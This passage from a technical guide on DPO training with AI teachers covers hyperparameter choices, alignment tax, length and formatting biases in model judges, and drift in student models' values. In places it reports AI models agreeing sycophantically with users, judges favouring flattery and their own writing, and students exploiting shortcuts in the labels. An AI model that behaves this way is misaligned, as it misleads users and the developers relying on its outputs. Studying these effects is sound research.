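Published settings vary widely. The table includes settings from *MiniCPM* (2024), the report on a 2.4-billion-parameter model; *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025); and *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which trained Llama models on people's differing values. It also includes the setting that worked best for conversation with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2026). Every run began after SFT.

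| Run | Beta | Learning rate | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MiniCPM*, 2.4B | – | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 |
| Fisch and colleagues, PaLM 2 XS | Best of seven from 0.01 to 100 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | About 5 |
| *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality*, Tülu 3 8B | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 |
| *Cultivating Pluralism*, Llama 8B and 70B | 0.05, or 0.2 in one case | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | Usually best after 1 |
| *Advantage-Guided Distillation*, teachers of 7B to 13B | 0.05 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 |
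| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen2.5 0.5B and 1.5B | 0.01, 0.1 or 1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | – |
| *Olmo 3*, 7B Instruct | 5, divided by answer length | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| *Olmo 3*, 32B Think | 5, divided by answer length | 7 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 |
| Mahadik and colleagues, Qwen3 4B | 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | – |

The learning rates differ almost 300-fold. Olmo 3's loss divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the answer, so its much higher beta of 5 is not directly comparable with the others. For a 500-token answer, the effective beta is 5 ÷ 500 = 0.01.

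Copying a setting from another project is risky. Mahadik and colleagues trained five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with many combinations of beta and learning rate. They compared the 4B results by Elo, a rating based on wins and losses. The best and worst combinations were 295 points apart, so the best would win about 84.5% of comparisons between them. DPO improved on the SFT model by 176 points, but the worst settings produced a model that was worse than the SFT model.

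The best learning rate rose between the 0.6B and 1.7B models and then tended to fall as models grew. The ranking of settings could change sharply between neighbouring sizes, and settings did not carry over reliably to another dataset. Choosing settings by testing them on a tiny model is also risky, since two model judges agreed closely on the best settings for the larger students but disagreed for the 0.6B one.

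Short trial runs are a better way to save money, since the first 20–30% of training gave useful information about the final ranking. A developer could try three learning rates with three values of beta, run all nine combinations for a quarter of the planned steps, and finish only the best two. This costs the same as 3.75 full runs, rather than nine. A reasonable starting grid is a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁷, 1 × 10⁻⁶ or 2 × 10⁻⁶ and a beta of 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1.

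The choice of beta also depends on how similar the answers in each pair are. *Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue* (2026) used pairs with nearly the same meaning but different styles. It set beta to 0.1 because a larger value was expected to limit the change in style and a smaller one to risk overtraining. The paper describes 0.1 as a cautious starting point, not the result of a search.

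Developers with little GPU memory often train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and leave the original weights unchanged. The most common kind, LoRA, adds two narrow matrices beside a large one, and the adapter's rank sets how narrow they are. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 adapter has 131,072 trainable weights, less than 1% of the original 16.8 million. If the adapter starts from the finished SFT model, switching it off restores the reference model, so the GPU need not hold a second copy. Adapters usually need a higher learning rate than full training, so rank and learning rate are best tested together.

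### Deciding when to stop

Mahadik and colleagues found that the loss on held-out pairs was an unreliable guide for choosing settings. They scored each choice of settings from 0 (the best available) to 1 (the worst). The settings with the lowest held-out loss scored an average of 0.62 on conversation tests and 0.50 on tests of knowledge and reasoning. For the 0.6B model, they were the worst available for conversation.

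Zephyr reached near-perfect accuracy on its training pairs without apparent harm, so that alone is not a reason to stop training. The following signs are more useful.

| Sign | Likely problem | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The student repeats itself or writes strings of numbers | It has moved too far from the reference model | Stop, then raise beta or lower the learning rate |
| The chosen answers' log-probability falls steeply while the margin grows | Likelihood displacement | Read new outputs, then remove similar pairs or add an SFT term |
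| Task scores fall at two checkpoints in a row | Overtraining | Return to the best checkpoint |
| Training loss is far below held-out loss | The student is memorising individual verdicts | Use fewer epochs or label smoothing |

In *Cultivating Pluralism*, a 70-billion-parameter Llama began to count or repeat itself at the end of its answers, so its developers raised beta from 0.05 to 0.2. In *Olmo 3*, scores rose and then fell as the amount of preference data increased, and the peak differed between tasks, so the team tuned the amount of data along with the learning rate.

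To spot these problems, the developer should plot the log-probabilities of chosen and rejected answers separately, since a chart of the margin alone looks healthy even when both are falling. It also helps to save a checkpoint every tenth of the run and run each one on the same 50 to 100 prompts.

### Losses on other abilities

Training on preferences can weaken abilities that the pairs do not cover, an effect researchers call an alignment tax. MiniCPM's developers measured it in 2024 after training the model with DPO for one epoch, mainly on UltraFeedback.

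| Test | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) | 6.89 | 7.25 |
| C-Eval (knowledge, in Chinese) | 51.13 | 48.64 |
| CMMLU (knowledge, in Chinese) | 51.07 | 48.37 |
| MMLU (knowledge, in English) | 53.46 | 53.05 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 68.25 | 65.67 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 53.83 | 53.37 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 50.00 | 51.22 |
| Average of 11 tests, without MT-Bench | 52.33 | 51.60 |

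The average fell by only 0.7 points, but the scores for Chinese and common sense each fell by more than 2. UltraFeedback is an English dataset, which may explain why Chinese fell more than English. The developers had added their own preference pairs for code and maths. Both coding scores rose slightly and both maths scores fell by less than half a point, so the extra pairs may have protected these abilities.

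Later results are mixed. Zhang and colleagues' smallest student, a 0.5-billion-parameter model, scored 34.2% on GSM8K after SFT and 30.6% after DPO. Their 1.5-billion-parameter student lost only 0.7 points and improved on two other tests. In Kwon and colleagues' experiments, DPO cut a Llama student's average on general benchmarks from 40.18 to 35.48 with one dataset but raised it slightly with another. *Advantage-Guided Distillation* reports a small gain with the same student and the first dataset. The same model and data can therefore produce either a large loss or a small gain, and the training settings may be responsible.

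Standard benchmarks can also miss a change for the worse. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled during DPO, and that later reinforcement learning did not remove the behaviour. Training only on pairs judged by a GPT model produced less sycophancy than training only on pairs labelled by the size of the model that wrote each response.

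A developer can guard against such losses by testing the SFT model and every candidate checkpoint in the same way, on each language and skill that matters to users, and deciding beforehand how large a drop is acceptable. If scores in one area drop too far, the easiest remedy is to use an earlier checkpoint or a lower learning rate. Adding preference pairs from that area takes more work, but lets the student keep training on the others.

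## Finding and reducing inherited biases of length, format and style

Benchmarks can reveal lost knowledge, but a student may score higher by writing long, heavily formatted or flattering answers, especially when a model is the judge. These habits often come from the teacher's preferences. If the teacher tends to prefer longer answers, the chosen answers in the dataset will be longer on average, and DPO can teach the student to write longer answers too.

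### From the teacher's preference to the student's habit

Suppose the longer answer wins 65% of pairs and the student learns nothing else from them. As with inconsistent verdicts, the loss is lowest at a margin that matches this share:

**margin = log(0.65 ÷ 0.35) = 0.62**

With beta at 0.1, the log-ratio moves by 6.2 in favour of the longer answer, which multiplies the odds of writing it instead of the shorter one by about 490.

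| Pairs won by the longer answer | Margin | Change in log-ratio at beta 0.1 | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 2.0 | 7 |
| 65% | 0.62 | 6.2 | 490 |
| 73% | 0.99 | 9.9 | 21,000 |
| 82% | 1.52 | 15.2 | 3.8 million |

Real datasets cover most of this range, from 55% in Curci and colleagues' judged data to 82% in their fixed-pair data. Real student models shift less than the table implies, because training ends early and some of the verdicts are explained by other differences between the answers.

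A slight difference in length between chosen and rejected answers can lead a model trained with DPO to write much longer answers. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two sets of human-labelled pairs. Chosen answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in the dialogue set, compared with 37.9 and 35.2 in the summary set. After ordinary DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long as those in the data, and lower values of beta made them longer still.

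The student's implicit reward, which is beta times the log-ratio of the student's probability for an answer to the reference model's, helps to explain this. The reward hardly depended on length for answers in the dataset, but length explained 30–46% of its variation for answers the trained student wrote. A developer who checked only the training pairs would have missed the problem.

More recent student models have lengthened their answers less. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) used MultiPref, a public dataset with 227 human annotators. DPO increased the average answer length from 289 to 385 tokens for a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 310 to 378 tokens for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

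Repeated rounds of DPO can make length bias much worse, because each round starts from answers that are already longer. Liu, Zhou and colleagues ran three rounds on a 7-billion-parameter model in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), with a reward model supplying the labels. The average answer grew to about 5,600 characters, nearly three times the length of GPT-4's.

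A bias towards certain formatting can spread in the same way. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) removed every pair containing bold text from a reward model's training data, then added a few pairs in which the bold version won. When these made up 0.7% of the data, the reward model's preference for bold text rose from 57.5% to 88%. They then used biased and unbiased reward models to label pairs for DPO. The Llama 3 student used more bold text and lists after training on any of these labels, including those from the reward model with no added bias.

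However, the student model does not always inherit the judge's bias. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 Turbo preferred an answer with bold text to the same answer without it 89.5% of the time. Zephyr, which learned from GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback, preferred the bold version only 37.5% of the time. The comparison is loose because an earlier version of GPT-4 produced those ratings. Zhang and colleagues suggest that asking GPT-4 about specific qualities, such as truthfulness and honesty, kept its ratings focused on content.

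Not every pattern in the labels changes what the student writes. In MultiPref, formatted answers won about as often as long ones, but DPO raised the share of formatted answers by at most 3.5 percentage points, which could be chance.

### What model judges favour

Zhang and colleagues tested judges on pairs of answers that were identical except for one feature. For each feature, they took 200 answers that contained it and removed it to make the second answer in each pair. A judge unaffected by the feature would choose each version half the time.

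| Feature | GPT-4 Turbo's preference for the version with it |
|---|---|
| Bold text | 89.5% |
| Affirmative tone | 88.8% |
| Links | 87.3% |
| Emojis | 86.8% |
| Exclamation marks | 80.5% |
| Lists | 75.8% |

People also tend to choose longer answers with lists, bold text and exclamation marks, though less strongly than GPT-4. They do not share its preference for emojis and links. These comparisons use datasets with different prompts and answers, so they show the direction of the difference more reliably than its size.

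Judges differ in how they treat length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested this by padding complete answers with filler and, separately, by cutting answers short. Three of the five judges favoured the padded versions, with bias scores from 0.24 to 0.44, where zero means no preference. Claude scored −0.12, a slight preference for the unpadded answer. These four judges also rated the truncated answer worse in 88–100% of cases. Using both tests helps distinguish a bias towards length from a reasonable preference for complete answers.

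Flattery is harder to detect because it can look like politeness. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested each of five features on 100 queries. GPT-4o wrote the answers and rewrote them to be longer, more structured, more technical, more flattering or vaguer. To keep the comparison fair, the team then had GPT-4o rewrite each altered answer without the feature, so that both versions in a pair were rewrites. Three people judged each pair.

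People chose the flattering version about half the time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose it about 75–85% of the time. Four open reward models were close to people on flattery but disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness. Developers who use a chat model as the judge should therefore watch for flattery, and those who use a reward model should also check for jargon and vague claims.

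Newer reward models are still biased towards agreeing with the user. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models, each only on questions it judged correctly when the user offered no opinion. When the user suggested an answer, all five significantly favoured agreement, although the four newer models did much better than the oldest. The paper classes this bias as one that simple linear corrections to a reward model do not remove.

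A teacher may also favour its own writing or that of related models. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng that model judges recognise and favour their own answers. When Zhang and colleagues ranked chat models with a Llama-based reward model, a small Llama model still ranked above GPT-4 after they corrected for bold text and lists. They think the reward model's preference for Llama text probably explains this, but they did not measure how self-preference changes training labels or the students trained on them. In Petukhova and colleagues' tutoring experiment, GPT-5 usually ranked its own replies above the student's, while people slightly preferred the student's.

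### Auditing the pairs before training

An audit needs no GPU and takes a few steps:

1. Measure the feature in both answers of every pair, for example by counting words, list items or bold phrases.
2. Set aside the pairs in which the two answers are equal on that feature.
3. Calculate how often the answer with more of it won the remaining pairs.
4. Repeat the calculation for each type of prompt and each language.

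To measure a bias toward flattery, the developer needs a judge model from outside the teacher's family to label flattering answers, and people to check a sample of its labels. For self-preference, the developer counts how often the teacher preferred an answer from its own family to one from another family. With 2,000 pairs that differ on a feature, the 95% confidence interval for how often the answer with that feature wins is about plus or minus two percentage points.

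Published audits of human-labelled data allow some comparison. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 examples from the Skywork reward data, which many open reward models are trained on. The MultiPref figures are converted from the log-odds that Ferrara and colleagues report.

| Feature | Dataset | Share of differing pairs won |
|---|---|---|
| At least one and a half times as many words | MultiPref | 73% |
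| Headings, lists or other Markdown formatting | MultiPref | 73% |
| Structured layout | Skywork | 65.5% |
| Technical jargon | Skywork | 54.4% |

Checking each type of prompt separately matters because opposite biases can cancel out. Suppose bullet points are more common in the chosen answers to requests for advice, and more common by the same amount in the rejected answers to maths questions. If the two groups are the same size, the audit will show no overall bias. But Curci and colleagues point out that a student model can distinguish the types of prompt and learn a different shortcut for each.

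Longer answers may win more than half of comparisons because they are better, so a share above 50% does not prove bias. Ferrara and colleagues prove that the labels alone are not enough to tell bias from quality. If every annotator favours a feature equally, the labels are the same as if the feature really made answers better. Comparing several annotators' labels can show which of them favours a feature more, but a single teacher's labels don't allow that comparison.

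The developer therefore needs evidence from outside the labels. They can give the teacher pairs that differ only in the feature, as Zhang and colleagues did, or have people label a random sample of the pairs the teacher labelled, as for debiased DPO. If the teacher chooses answers from its own family more often than people do, the difference is an estimate of its self-preference. If no people are available, a judge from an unrelated family can provide a rough check, though it may share the teacher's other biases.

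The developer can also train a simple classifier to tell chosen answers from rejected ones, as a test for shortcuts nobody thought to measure. If the classifier succeeds almost every time, the student may be able to fit the labels without learning what makes an answer good.

### Safety pairs that reveal who wrote them

This problem was severe in *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared several sources of preference pairs for safety training. The researchers trained six students with 7 or 8 billion parameters, first by SFT on general and safety data, then by DPO on 10,000 safety prompts. Each student then answered 100 harmful requests, and GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table gives the percentage of answers rated 5.

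| Student | GPT-4o's answer over the student's | Best over worst from 11 models | Original human-labelled pairs | Best over worst of the student's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53 | 25 | 22 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56 | 30 | 27 | 16 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 30 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 52 | 5 | 25 | 3 |
| Qwen2 7B | 66 | 30 | 35 | 27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66 | 39 | 41 | 29 |

A reward model chose the best and worst answers for the second and fourth columns of figures. Training on the student's own answers gave the lowest rate of harmful answers for all six students. Always marking GPT-4o's answer as chosen did far worse, even though GPT-4o also graded the test. All these sources gave similar results on general benchmarks, so a developer who ran only those benchmarks would have missed the difference in harmful answers.

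Wang and colleagues attribute this to the students learning to recognise GPT-4o's writing. When the chosen answers came from GPT-4o, the DPO loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, and a linear classifier separated the chosen and rejected answers almost perfectly. When both answers came from the student, the loss fell slowly and the classifier made more mistakes. The safest students were trained on datasets whose answers were moderately difficult for the classifier to separate. If the two answers are nearly indistinguishable, the pair may contain little information about safety.

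The team tried to find the shortcut in a related dataset, which paired human-chosen answers with the student's own. Before any correction, 51% of the student's test answers were fully harmful. The figure was 49% after matching the average length of chosen and rejected answers, 60% after removing formatting marks, and 53% after matching relevance scores. None of these obvious features explained the result, so correcting for them may leave the real shortcut in place.

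The main comparison changes both who wrote the answers and how the preferred answer was chosen. GPT-4o's answer automatically counted as the better one, while a reward model chose between the student's own answers. The comparison with the 11-model pool is fairer because a reward model chose the pairs in both cases. The student's own answers still did better there, but by much less. With only 100 test prompts, some of the gaps, such as Qwen2's 30% against 27%, could be due to chance.

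The results also depend on the definition of a failure. A cruder test counts any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a failure. By that measure, five of the six students did worse after training on their own answers than after training on the 11-model pool, and the sixth did equally well. Students trained on their own answers may often avoid harm without using a standard refusal phrase, and the phrase count would treat those answers as failures even where GPT-4o would rate them as safe. A developer should have people read some of the answers before relying on either measure.

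These results fit the evidence that several writers are better than one fixed pair. For safety, however, the student's own answers are a better starting point than a varied pool, provided each pair contains a clear difference in safety. That condition matters because pairs of two refusals made a student refuse less in Razin and colleagues' experiment.

### Penalising length in the loss

Park and colleagues add the difference in length to the DPO margin:

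**loss = −log σ(margin + alpha × (length of chosen answer − length of rejected answer))**

Alpha sets the strength of the correction. If alpha is 0.005 and the chosen answer is 200 tokens longer than the rejected one, the extra term is 1. At the start of training, this lowers the pair's weight from 0.50 to 0.27. If the chosen answer is 200 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.73. The student therefore learns most from pairs in which the shorter answer was preferred.

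On dialogue and summaries, the length term made answers much shorter without a statistically significant change in win rate, as judged by GPT-4. Raising beta also limits length, but it limits every other change too. At the same average length, students trained with the length term had win rates up to about 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries than those trained with a high beta.

On dialogue, the ordinary DPO student reached its highest win rate within the first tenth of an epoch, when its answers were already almost twice as long as the SFT model's. The student trained with the penalty kept improving over two epochs and finished with a higher win rate and answers about half as long.

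Liu and colleagues applied the same penalty in the second and third rounds of their on-policy training. Arena-Hard, one of their tests, has 500 difficult user queries.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, plain | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.7% | 12.4% | 13.0% | 6.59 |
| One round of DPO | 29.6% | 30.4% | 22.1% | 6.50 |
| Three rounds | 45.5% | 57.6% | 18.1% | 6.41 |
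| Three rounds with the penalty | 50.5% | 50.3% | 20.7% | 7.02 |

The penalty cut the average answer from about 5,600 characters to 2,045. The plain win rate fell, but the other three scores rose. However, accuracy on GSM8K dropped from 73.7% after the first round to 65.8% after the third. Liu and colleagues do not report GSM8K accuracy after three rounds without the penalty, so either the penalty or the repeated training could be responsible for the drop. Maths answers often need written working, so they are a sensible check for any length correction.

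Other methods change how the loss treats long answers. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) adjusts the probability of each answer to reduce the effect of length. It reports better performance, especially in reasoning, with answers 10–40% shorter. Dividing log-ratios by answer length, as Olmo 3 does, is simpler but does not remove every shortcut. Curci and colleagues' fixed-pair students did poorly even with that version of the loss.

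### Learning how large the bias is

A length penalty requires the developer to choose its strength in advance. Bias-adjusted DPO (BA-DPO), which Ferrara and colleagues introduced in September 2026, instead estimates the strength during training. It works for any feature that a program can detect:

**loss = −log σ(margin + θ × (feature in chosen answer − feature in rejected answer))**

For a yes-or-no feature, each value in the brackets is 1 or 0. If θ has risen to 1, a pair in which only the chosen answer has the feature starts with a weight of 0.27, because the bias already explains part of the verdict. If only the rejected answer has the feature, the weight is 0.73. Pairs in which both answers or neither answer has it are unaffected. Each extra feature adds one parameter to train.

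The team first tested this with a bias of known size. They added signatures to UltraFeedback answers and simulated 60 annotators, most of whom favoured certain names. The Qwen reference model signed with a woman's name about 50% of the time. DPO raised this to 96%, while BA-DPO raised it only to 55%. Across two name features and two models, BA-DPO removed 81–95% of the change DPO caused, without lowering the score from a separate reward model.

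The next table shows the length results for MultiPref. The gap measures how much the student's implicit reward relies on length. It equals the reward's accuracy at predicting human choices when the answers differ greatly in length, minus its accuracy when they do not. Zero is ideal, and a negative value suggests a bias towards short answers. SamPO is another correction for length.

| Training | Qwen 0.5B, tokens | Qwen 0.5B, gap | Llama 8B, tokens | Llama 8B, gap |
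|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 289 | – | 310 | – |
| DPO | 385 | 0.126 | 378 | 0.095 |
| DPO with Park and colleagues' penalty | 311 | −0.040 | 317 | −0.038 |
| SamPO | 421 | 0.088 | 383 | 0.061 |
| BA-DPO | 341 | 0.019 | 344 | 0.034 |

The length penalty shortened answers most, but the negative gaps suggest that it went too far. BA-DPO removed about half of the added length and most of the gap. Its effect on quality is less certain. For Llama, the reward model's average score fell from 6.5 after DPO to 6.1 after BA-DPO, but this reward model gave higher scores to every method that produced longer answers, so the drop may only reflect the shorter length.

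One shared value of θ worked about as well as a separate value for each annotator, which is encouraging for a developer with a single AI teacher. But all the labels in these experiments came from people or simulated annotators, so BA-DPO still needs testing on a real AI teacher's verdicts. It also corrects only the features the developer names. By default, it keeps the reference model's tendencies, so a student that wrote too much after SFT will probably continue to do so.

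### Changing the pairs instead

Some corrections change the data instead of the loss. The simplest is to balance the pairs so that the longer answer wins half of them. If it wins 6,500 of 10,000, the developer can drop 3,000 of those and keep 7,000 pairs. It is better to balance within each type of prompt and to match the size of the length differences, not just the number of wins. Dropping pairs loses data, and some of the discarded answers may have won because they included something useful.

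Deleting every pair that contains a feature wastes much more data. When Zhang and colleagues did this for bold text and lists, they lost 57% of their pairs. The reward model trained on the rest had almost no format bias but was worse at judging everything else, as the table shows for four parts of RewardBench. Their alternative gives the reward model two outputs, one for quality and one for format, and trains the quality score to have little correlation with the amount of formatting.

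| Reward model | Preference for bold | Preference for lists | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 89.0% | 92.5% | 98.3 | 71.4 | 83.1 | 85.1 |
| Formatted pairs deleted | 49.0% | 52.5% | 92.2 | 64.4 | 75.5 | 81.4 |
| Separate quality and format outputs | 50.5% | 53.0% | 97.2 | 72.8 | 82.9 | 89.7 |

The two-output method removed the bias with almost no downside. It is useful when a reward model labels the pairs for DPO, but it cannot directly correct the judgments of a closed chat model.

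Counterfactual augmentation adds training pairs instead of removing them. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer. They kept the chosen answer unchanged, so the new pairs trained the reward model to penalise the feature. At the token prices assumed for the break-even estimate, a thousand rewrites of 500 input and 400 output tokens each would cost about $5.

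After this training, the reward models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points on vagueness, 17.1 on jargon and 3.4 on length, while overall RewardBench scores hardly changed. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% on structured answers and from 40.6% to 44.4% on flattery. There had been no excess preference to remove in these two cases, because the original reward models preferred structured answers about as often as people did and flattering ones slightly less often.

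The experiment covered reward models, not students trained with DPO. A student could also learn a new shortcut if GPT-4o's rewriting leaves traces only in the rejected answers. Having the same model rewrite both answers, with the feature added to only one, would reduce that risk. The developer should also include some pairs in which the answer with the feature is better, so that the student does not learn to avoid the feature everywhere.

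### When one bias replaces another

Removing one bias can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning with and without a length penalty. The penalty shortened answers but also made the model overconfident and less accurate on TriviaQA. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not fall, so a developer who used only that test would have missed the harm.

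Ferrara and colleagues saw something similar with DPO. With a stronger length penalty (alpha = 0.02), the small Qwen student's answers shrank to 138 tokens, but the share with Markdown formatting rose to 70%, compared with 62% after ordinary DPO. In their experiment with names, correcting only one of the two biased features removed only part of that bias and left the other in place.

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for correcting bias in preference learning and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out this kind of substitution. They also proved that no score on a fixed set of answers can rule it out, because the problem may appear only in what the model writes after training. They recommend measuring length, confidence, flattery and accuracy together on the trained model's own answers.

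### Keeping the length and formatting readers want

Some of what these methods remove may be useful. A list can make instructions easier to follow, and a fuller answer can save a reader from asking again. In the Chatbot Arena data that Zhang and colleagues examined, the answers that real users preferred averaged 192 words, while the others averaged 160. Ferrara and colleagues accept that length has no natural target and that deciding which features count as bias is a value judgement.

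A reasonable aim is to remove only the part of the teacher's preference that readers do not share. Suppose the teacher prefers the longer answer in 70% of pairs and people prefer it in 60% of a random sample of the same pairs. The developer could fix θ in the BA-DPO loss at the difference between the two preferences:

**θ = log(0.70 ÷ 0.30) − log(0.60 ÷ 0.40) = 0.44**

Using the same pairs for both shares matters because any real advantage of the longer answers then affects both. Ferrara and colleagues suggest estimating the level of bias from a small set of trusted judgements but have not tested this approach. With 400 human labels, the 60% has a margin of error of about five points, so θ could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.65. A developer could train one student near each end of that range and ask readers which student's answers they prefer.

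## Checking for inherited values and hidden traits

Training can pass on a teacher's leanings on politics, religion or when to refuse a request, as well as its habits of length and formatting, which are easier to measure. It can also narrow the range of answers a student gives. In some experiments, students have picked up traits from data that looked unrelated to those traits.

### Whose judgements a model judge matches

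People disagree about whether a comment is offensive or an email polite, so it matters which people a judge agrees with. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, had 23 open-weight models rate the politeness of emails, the intimacy of tweets and the offensiveness of Reddit comments on a five-point scale. They compared each model's probabilities for the five ratings with the ratings that different groups of annotators had given:

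**similarity = 1 − (share of ratings that would have to move × steps moved) ÷ 4**

An average rating would hide some disagreements. Four men and four women gave one Reddit comment the same average rating. Two of the men chose the second-lowest rating and two the middle one, while two of the women chose the lowest, one the middle and one the highest.

When the prompt did not mention any group, every model came closest to college-educated annotators, and most came closer to White annotators than to Black or Asian ones. For instruction-tuned models, the average gap between similarity to White annotators and similarity to Black annotators was 0.047, equivalent to moving about 19% of the ratings by one step. Similarity to men and similarity to women hardly differed.

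Other studies' findings only partly match these. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared models' and people's views of what is reasonable. The models were again closer to white and more educated respondents, but also closer to men and to people aged 45 or over. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) found that models did not generally agree more with one group. On Reddit comments from the same source, the models it tested agreed more with white annotators but less with college-educated ones. Within a dataset, different models usually favoured the same groups' views, so adding a second judge model may not correct the first one's bias.

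Telling the judge to answer as a member of a particular group is not a reliable remedy. When Occhipinti and colleagues tested this, instruction-tuned judges moved closer to majority groups and further from minority groups, especially when judging offensiveness.

The answers can also leave out some people's values. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India read everyday requests and chose between answers that reflected different values. For example, a reply to a grieving person can appeal to their faith or offer secular advice. Preferences varied widely within every country. In English, all 21 models in the study leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and their answers matched only 41% of people's preferences.

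This limits what DPO can learn, whoever labels the pairs. When the researchers sampled four answers to a prompt from one model, on average only 15% of the sets included an answer with traditional values. In the other sets, a person who holds those values has no suitable answer to choose. Asking the model to write four answers representing diverse values in a single reply raised the share to 60%. Student models learned differing preferences much better from such answers than from answers sampled from 21 models.

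### How far training moves the student's values

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the positions that Llama and Qwen students took during training on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. The students answered 550 questions five times each, and GPT-4o classified every answer as supporting, neutral or opposing.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) had the larger effect. Neither of the two SFT datasets was meant to teach political views, but both changed how a 3-billion-parameter Llama student answered questions about immigration. WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with GPT-3.5, raised the student's share of neutral answers by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of training. Bhatia and colleagues trace this neutrality to GPT-3.5, which often avoided taking sides. Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, raised the share of supportive answers by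 15 percentage points.

DPO on UltraFeedback reduced neutral answers by 10 to 13 points on abortion, immigration and climate change. A developer might reasonably care about a shift of that size, though Bhatia and colleagues call such changes minimal. They attribute the small effect to the data, in which the chosen and rejected answers usually take similar positions. When they built pairs with one answer supporting immigration and the other opposing it, DPO towards support raised the student's share of supportive answers by 53 points. DPO towards opposition, a position the SFT model rarely expressed, moved the student only partway.

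Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested training data that favours one side only some of the time. They took US survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers, and varied the share of training examples that matched each group.

On questions covered in training, the students' answers were more skewed than the training data. This happened with every model and training method, although the effect was weaker when the final training stage was reinforcement learning rather than DPO. Answers to questions left out of training shifted in the same direction, but less.

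DPO can magnify a slight political preference, just as it can magnify a slight preference for longer answers. If the teacher favours one side in 60% of otherwise equal pairs, a student that began evenly balanced would favour that side in 98% of its answers when trained to the lowest possible loss at a beta of 0.1. Training usually stops well before that point.

DPO was also poor at removing a leaning the student already had. Training on balanced pairs left most of the leaning in place, and students with extreme leanings needed pairs that clearly favoured the other side. A second round of SFT on roughly balanced data worked from every starting point. A developer who finds an unwanted leaning after SFT should therefore correct the SFT data before starting DPO.

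The labels in these experiments came from survey results or from the researchers' design, so training on a real teacher's verdicts may produce shifts of a different size. Some of the teacher's apparent influence may also come from the student's base model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models built on Llama and Gemma showed different value biases even when trained on the same preference data.

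### The case against a single judge

In *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025) argue that training on feedback from people or models reduces disputed moral questions to vague words such as "harmless". They criticise an Anthropic prompt that asks which answer "a wise, ethical, polite, and friendly person" would be more likely to give. These virtues can conflict, and the less harmful of two answers may still be harmful. They also warn that AI feedback might reduce hate speech in Western contexts but work less well elsewhere.

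Using one teacher makes this more serious, because a single interpretation of "polite" or "harmless" decides every pair. With several human labellers, disagreements at least show up in the data. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human judgements on each item and found that model judges tracked people's ratings less well on answers people disagreed about.

AI feedback at least allows people to inspect the rubric when it is written down. Critics can quote Anthropic's written criterion, whereas Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues note that the company had earlier let human labellers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. A developer can publish a rubric, invite objections, change a line and have the teacher relabel the pairs for a few dollars per thousand.

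However, publishing the rubric does not reveal how the teacher will apply it. A clear instruction can have the opposite of its intended effect, as the failed attempts to make judges represent minority groups show. After changing a rubric to serve a particular group, the developer should compare the new labels with judgements from members of that group.

### Loss of variety

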